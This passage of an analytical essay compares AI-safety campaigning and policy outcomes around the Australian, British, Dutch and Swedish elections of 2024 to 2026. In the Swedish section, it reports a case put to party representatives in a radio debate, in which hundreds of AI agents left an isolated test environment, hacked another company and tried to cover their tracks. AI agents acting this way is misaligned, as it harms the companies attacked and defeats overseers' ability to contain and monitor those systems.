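When the government announced the institute, Sadler said in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) that it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. Sadler did not mention the scorecard, and the group said it had been calling for an institute since 2023. Even if Sadler is right, the credit belongs to several years of lobbying, only a few weeks of which fell during an election campaign.

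The best evidence that the campaign had an effect is the timing of the institute. When the election came, Labor had left its Seoul promise unfulfilled for a year, and the minister who made it then lost his job. His successor, Ayres, preferred light regulation and could easily have dropped the promise. But the campaign had spent the weeks before the vote pointing out that Australia was the only signatory not to have acted, and Ayres had its letter from his first day. The government announced the institute just over six months later. The campaign may have kept the promise from being dropped, though a civil servant with a list of unmet international commitments could have done the same.

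There are several reasons to doubt that the scorecard mattered much. It was meant to get commitments before the vote, but it got none from Labor, which won. The Business Council of Australia had also called for an AI safety institute, and unions had been running their own campaign for government action on AI, according to ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025). With business and unions both in favour and a cost of about A$7 million a year, Labor had little reason to refuse the institute. It turned down the AI Act, which the Productivity Commission had advised against for the time being. Labor might well have made both choices without the scorecard.

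The group has said that tens of thousands of Australians used the scorecard to look up candidates, but this is its own figure and doesn't show how many changed their vote. About 18 million people were enrolled, so even 50,000 users would have been less than 0.3% of voters, or about 330 in each seat if spread evenly. A few hundred votes can decide a close seat, and an independent won the Sydney seat of Bradfield by 26. But Labor won 94 seats and had no reason to think that AI had hurt its result.

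Other countries provide only a weak comparison. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all had AI safety institutes before the Australian scorecard came out, which suggests that governments could set them up without a scorecard. But Australia had fallen behind, so it may have needed more of a push, and nobody can observe what its government would have done without the campaign.

The November 2026 rules are even harder to credit to the campaign. They came 18 months after the election, and The Queenslander described them as a response to the OpenAI breach. Years of lobbying may have affected how the government responded, since campaigners had been arguing for mandatory rules and independent testing long before the breach. Departmental briefings from before and after March 2025 could show whether officials were already planning an institute, and whether anyone in government considered the parties'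 scorecard answers.

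## The United Kingdom 2024, the Netherlands 2025 and Sweden 2026 compared

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before the British election of July 2024, although hardly any voters were asking for them. Its record since then is a rough test of whether parties keep promises on AI that few voters asked for. No large party seems to have made a similar promise in the Netherlands in 2025 or Sweden in 2026.

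### United Kingdom: a promise without voter pressure

The Conservative government had put frontier AI on the agenda itself. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He called the election on 22 May 2024, the day a follow-up summit ended in Seoul. The people who had pressed him to act were mainly researchers, advisers and AI companies.

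In its manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, the party's technology spokesman, had explained the idea in February 2024. Companies were sharing safety test results with the government voluntarily, and Labour would make them do so by law.

The Conservatives promised over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, partly to support research into AI's "safe and responsible use", but no new AI law. In office they had accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but argued that it was too early to do so. So the two main parties disagreed more about when to legislate than about whether the risk was real.

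AI existential risk did not become an issue in the United Kingdom's 2024 election campaign. The party leaders argued about tax, the health service and immigration. News coverage of AI was mostly about worries over deepfakes and about a businessman who got 179 votes in Brighton as "AI Steve", a candidate whose policies voters could shape by talking to a chatbot.

Two weeks after the election, the new government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek "appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but its list of bills did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, promised one for 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that the bill could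 also deal with copyright, over which musicians and writers were fighting the government. Kyle moved to another post in September. At the end of 2025, almost eighteen months after the election, the government had not published a draft.

Labour had a majority of more than 170, so the opposition could not have blocked legislation. The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament made that a crime in June 2025. Victims had campaigned for the ban, a Conservative peer had pursued it in the House of Lords, and no important industry depended on the practice being legal. Rules for AI developers had no comparable public pressure behind them and would have fallen mostly on American companies. The contrast suggests that pressure matters, but it cannot show how much of the delay came from voters' indifference and how much from fear of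 a dispute with Washington.

Keeping the AI Safety Institute was easier than passing the promised law, because the institute already had staff and a budget and needed no act of Parliament. Its new name, the AI Security Institute, reflected a shift towards national security.

British campaigners have since lobbied members of Parliament directly. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers from several parties had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Cross-party lobbying avoids the risk of the cause becoming tied to one party, but it had not produced a bill by then either.

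### Netherlands: little before the vote, more afterwards

PauseAI Netherlands, the Dutch branch of a group that wants an international pause on building more powerful AI, does not appear to have published a questionnaire or scorecard on the parties before the election of 29 October 2025. Housing, care and migration dominated the public debate, according to Free Press Unlimited's *Politieke Persvrijheidmeter*. AI did make the news eight days before the vote, when the Dutch data regulator warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote because their advice was unreliable. In 56% of cases the chatbots steered voters towards either the far-right PVV or the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025).

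Dutch parties did write about AI in their manifestos. *Dutch elections 2025* (2025), by Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, compared twelve of them. GreenLeft–Labour gave digital policy a full chapter that raised concerns about algorithms, the power of large technology companies and the effects on workers. Volt, a small pro-European party, wanted a minister for digital affairs. The VVD, the main centre-right party, treated AI as a source of economic growth and better security services, and proposed no limits on technology companies. The PVV largely ignored the subject. Waag judged the manifestos by its own priorities, such as privacy and public control of technology, and did not compare them on catastrophic risk.

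The Technology Voting Guide, which Rudy van Belkom's foundation publishes, gives some idea of how the parties were moving. It offers five possible solutions for each topic instead of a statement to accept or reject. Van Belkom told IO+ that many parties' answers had been fairly random in 2021 and 2023, but that a relatively large number had sharpened their positions in 2025. He thought the usual division between conservatives and progressives did not entirely apply, because some conservative parties wanted to experiment with AI as much as possible while established progressive parties wanted to slow down. But this is still a division between party families, and it could grow into the polarization that sceptics fear, with caution about AI becoming a left-wing position. Concern about extinction had not become polarized in this way, since a conservative Christian party was among those that later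 asked the government about it.

Politicians had little to gain from specialising in technology. Barbara Kathmann of GreenLeft–Labour had twice been named the most digitally aware member of parliament, yet her party put her 32nd on its list when polls gave it about 23 seats. According to Public Matters' *Digital expertise at risk of disappearing from Parliament* (2025), Kathmann blamed her portfolio, which she considered important but invisible, with no glamour, budget or minister. Public Matters is a lobbying firm with an interest in attracting clients, but the list position is a fact, and it suggests that her party did not expect the subject to win votes. A campaign that secures a promise from a sympathetic specialist may see that specialist leave parliament a few weeks later.

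The centrist party D66 and the PVV won 26 seats each (van Rij and Tordoir, 2025, *What the Dutch elections mean for the Netherlands and for Europe*). On 13 December, while D66 was trying to form a coalition, about 25 people joined a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam. They wanted the government to require ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence. Coalition talks were a good moment to ask for a new policy, but a protest that small could not have made any party fear losing votes.

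The Dutch coalition agreement mentioned artificial intelligence twice and asylum 31 times, according to *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy paper that Volt's leader, Laurens Dassen, submitted to the lower house in 2026. Dassen also counted motions, which are members' formal requests to the government. Members submitted three on AI in 2022, the first year with any, and more recently about 25 a year, roughly half a percent of all motions. Of the 69 motions Dassen classified, 40 were mainly about AI's opportunities and 29 expressed some concern, but only 8 asked for regulation.

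Even a successful motion can change little. In 2023 the house adopted Volt's motion asking each ministry to assess how AI would affect its work, over the prime minister's objection that this was too bureaucratic. According to Dassen, the house received only a general letter about risks and opportunities in response.

Dassen's own proposals went much further. He wanted the government to seek a worldwide coalition on AI, a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons, and criminal liability for people who break AI rules. He also wanted it to encourage researchers and companies such as ASML to develop a way of using the chips themselves to check where and how AI is being used. Volt's single seat shows that a low electoral threshold can bring loss of control over AI before parliament without any campaign, but one member cannot get a treaty adopted.

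A panel of citizens that helps the Dutch parliament scrutinise public spending asked at what point the state would stop AI development if AI became smarter than people. The state secretary replied in June 2026 that the European Union's AI Act contains no such limit and that the government was not planning around any single scenario (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en de impact op toekomstige generaties*).

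By November the cabinet was considering a safety institute modelled on Britain's, with an advisory report due in December. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the government also wanted to work with "middle powers" including Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The only money in the plan was €120 million for a European AI project, which the government had set aside in September. Dassen objected that AI could not be a top priority without a budget. If the Netherlands does create an institute, the 2025 election will have had little to do with it, because nobody seems to have made it an election demand.

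### Sweden: a single-issue party and three Saturdays of radio

Swedish campaigners went furthest in making human extinction from AI an election issue. Axel Wennström, an AI safety engineer working in San Francisco, founded the party RegleraAI.nu and led it with Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer. They warned that AI could end humanity within a few years, but also wrote about cyberattacks, engineered viruses and unemployment. The pause they wanted would still let people use existing systems.

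Swedes vote by choosing a party's ballot paper, and RegleraAI.nu was still looking for volunteers to distribute its own. It needed 4% of the vote, or about 270,000 votes, to enter parliament. All the parties outside parliament together won 1.58%, according to val.se's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026), and RegleraAI.nu received fewer than 1,000 votes.

This result is weak evidence about how many Swedes care about AI risk. The two blocs finished fewer than 50,000 votes apart, and anyone who voted for a party with no chance of reaching the 4% threshold gave up a say in which bloc came out ahead. Australian voters can rank a minor candidate first without giving up that say. An August poll by Novus is better evidence. AI was not among voters' ten most important issues, which included health care, schools, taxes and energy, even though AI agents had hacked a company only weeks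 before.

AI Sweden (2026), a national centre for applied AI, invited every parliamentary party onto an election-year podcast. Swedish public radio then broadcast three Saturday programmes on AI. The first covered democracy, the second covered the economy, and the third brought all eight parties together. On the first programme, on 22 August, Häggström raised the question of a pause. He put the risk of things going very badly for humanity at a double-digit percentage and wanted to hear that the parties took it seriously. He was one of the leaders of a party with under 1,000 votes, and getting his question to every party in parliament was probably the campaign's greatest success.

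The politicians answered on 5 September, eight days before the vote, in the debate where only the Green Party backed a pause. The presenter, Erika Mårtensson, had also given them a concrete case to discuss, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had left an isolated test environment, hacked another company and tried to cover their tracks. According to Heath, a guest on the first programme, none of them discussed it. They talked about security in terms of defence, institutes and competitiveness, and had no answer for a system that acts on its own and hides what it has done.

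The party representatives were much more fluent on tax, schools and jobs than on extinction. Ardalan Shekarabi, for the Social Democrats, talked about trainee posts, and the Liberals' Johan Britz wanted the lower school years to be free of screens. Heath attributed the difference to practice, since parties have argued about tax for generations. The programme also dropped two questions on other subjects, Heath's about who controls democratic debate on privately owned platforms and another guest's about oversight of police facial recognition. Heath is only one observer and had a question in the programme, but he does not think a pause is realistic, so he had no reason to exaggerate how poorly the parties handled it.

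The pause was the more ambitious of the campaign's two demands. Some of the politicians had mentioned AI safety institutes themselves, so if they had been asked about the other demand, a national institute, more might well have raised their hands and made a promise that somebody could later check.

The Greens' bloc narrowly won the election, but its parties could not agree on a government. On 30 November parliament re-elected the Moderate leader, Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister, and his new government was due to take office on 4 December, according to the Riksdag's *The elections and the formation of a government 2026* (2026). The only party in the radio debate to support a pause was left in opposition, even though its bloc had won more seats.

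On the same day, Hådén published Pause AI Sverige's call for cooperation across the blocs, and the group planned demonstrations for the next day. Cooperation would protect AI policy from changes of government, and it was plausible because the Centre Party had just crossed the bloc line to support Kristersson. But the call came too late to affect the talks that had just ended.

### Whether one country can influence AI development

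In the radio debate, Mårtensson asked the Swedish minister for digitalisation, Erik Slottner, about scientists who think AI could threaten humanity's existence within the coming four-year term. Slottner did not share their view, but said that if they were right, "the race is already run". He said AI was developing so fast elsewhere that it would be naive to think one minister could influence the Chinese government. He added that UNESCO had agreed guidelines on AI, but that it remained to be seen whether dictatorships would follow them.

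This reply combines an argument about Sweden's size with one about time. International negotiations may indeed be too slow if the danger is only four years away, but Slottner's argument is much weaker if it is fifteen years away. RegleraAI.nu's founders also expected very little time, but concluded that Sweden should start pressing the United States and China at once. If they are right about the timing, their plan is unlikely to succeed, but waiting is even less likely to work.

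Small countries have influenced agreements between great powers before. In 1958 Ireland proposed at the United Nations what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments signed ten years later. Both superpowers had come to want such a treaty because it would keep other states from getting the bomb. A pause would require the United States and China to limit themselves, which is harder to achieve. Ireland's example is therefore better evidence that a small country can influence such an agreement than that it can do so in time.

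Sweden and the Netherlands can also act through the European Union. Aerdts told parliament that dependence on American companies does not stop the Netherlands or the EU from regulating AI, because the AI Act covers every system sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. The Act also requires companies that make the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Britain, regulating alone, has a smaller market to offer and more reason to worry about American retaliation. But the EU's rules do not forbid building a dangerous model, and Dassen pointed out that in May 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses by a year.

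The Netherlands has a further advantage in ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government could therefore in principle slow AI development everywhere, and it already restricts what ASML sells to China. PauseAI treats these restrictions as a precedent, but the United States pushed for them, and it would presumably resist a Dutch rule that cut off the suppliers of its own AI companies. ASML also depends on American components. The machines that chipmakers already own would keep working for years, so new restrictions would only slow the growth of computing power.

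Heath offers a different reply, which does not require a country to influence others. He compares AI with electricity. Nobody paused electrification or won a race to achieve it, and its effect on each society depended on the power companies, safety rules and occupations that grew up around it. On this view, Sweden has plenty to do at home. The comparison works well for cyberattacks or mass unemployment, because a prepared country can recover from them, but it does not work for extinction.

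### What differs between the three

| | United Kingdom 2024 | Netherlands 2025 | Sweden 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised AI risk | The outgoing government, researchers and AI companies | Few people before the vote; PauseAI and Volt after it | A single-issue party and public radio |
| What parties offered | Labour: binding rules for the most powerful models. Conservatives: computing and research | Mostly investment in AI or control of technology companies | One of eight supported a pause |
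| What followed | Institute kept; no draft law by the end of 2025 | Government considering an institute in November 2026 | New government due to take office on 4 December 2026 |

Britain had the most specific promise and the least public campaigning, which suggests that parties can take positions on AI without voters demanding them. Labour probably adopted its policy because specialists inside and outside the party thought it sensible. When the policy became inconvenient, ministers did not have to worry that delaying it would anger a group of voters. The Australian scorecard was an attempt to create such a group, but Australian Labor never made a promise for those voters to defend.

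In Sweden the campaigners had an audience but asked for something that almost no party would accept. Volt made equally far-reaching proposals in the Dutch parliament, but without an election campaign to promote them. If campaigners in either country had asked for an institute before the vote, they could at least have found out whether a large party would commit to one. The Dutch cabinet's later interest suggests that a large party might have.

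The three elections also took place at different stages of AI's development. When Britain voted, most voters knew AI as a chatbot. By the time Sweden voted, AI agents had hacked into real companies, but the parties still preferred to talk about tax. Only the Swedish election tests whether such incidents can make AI risk a voting issue on their own, and they did not, at least in the two months before the vote.
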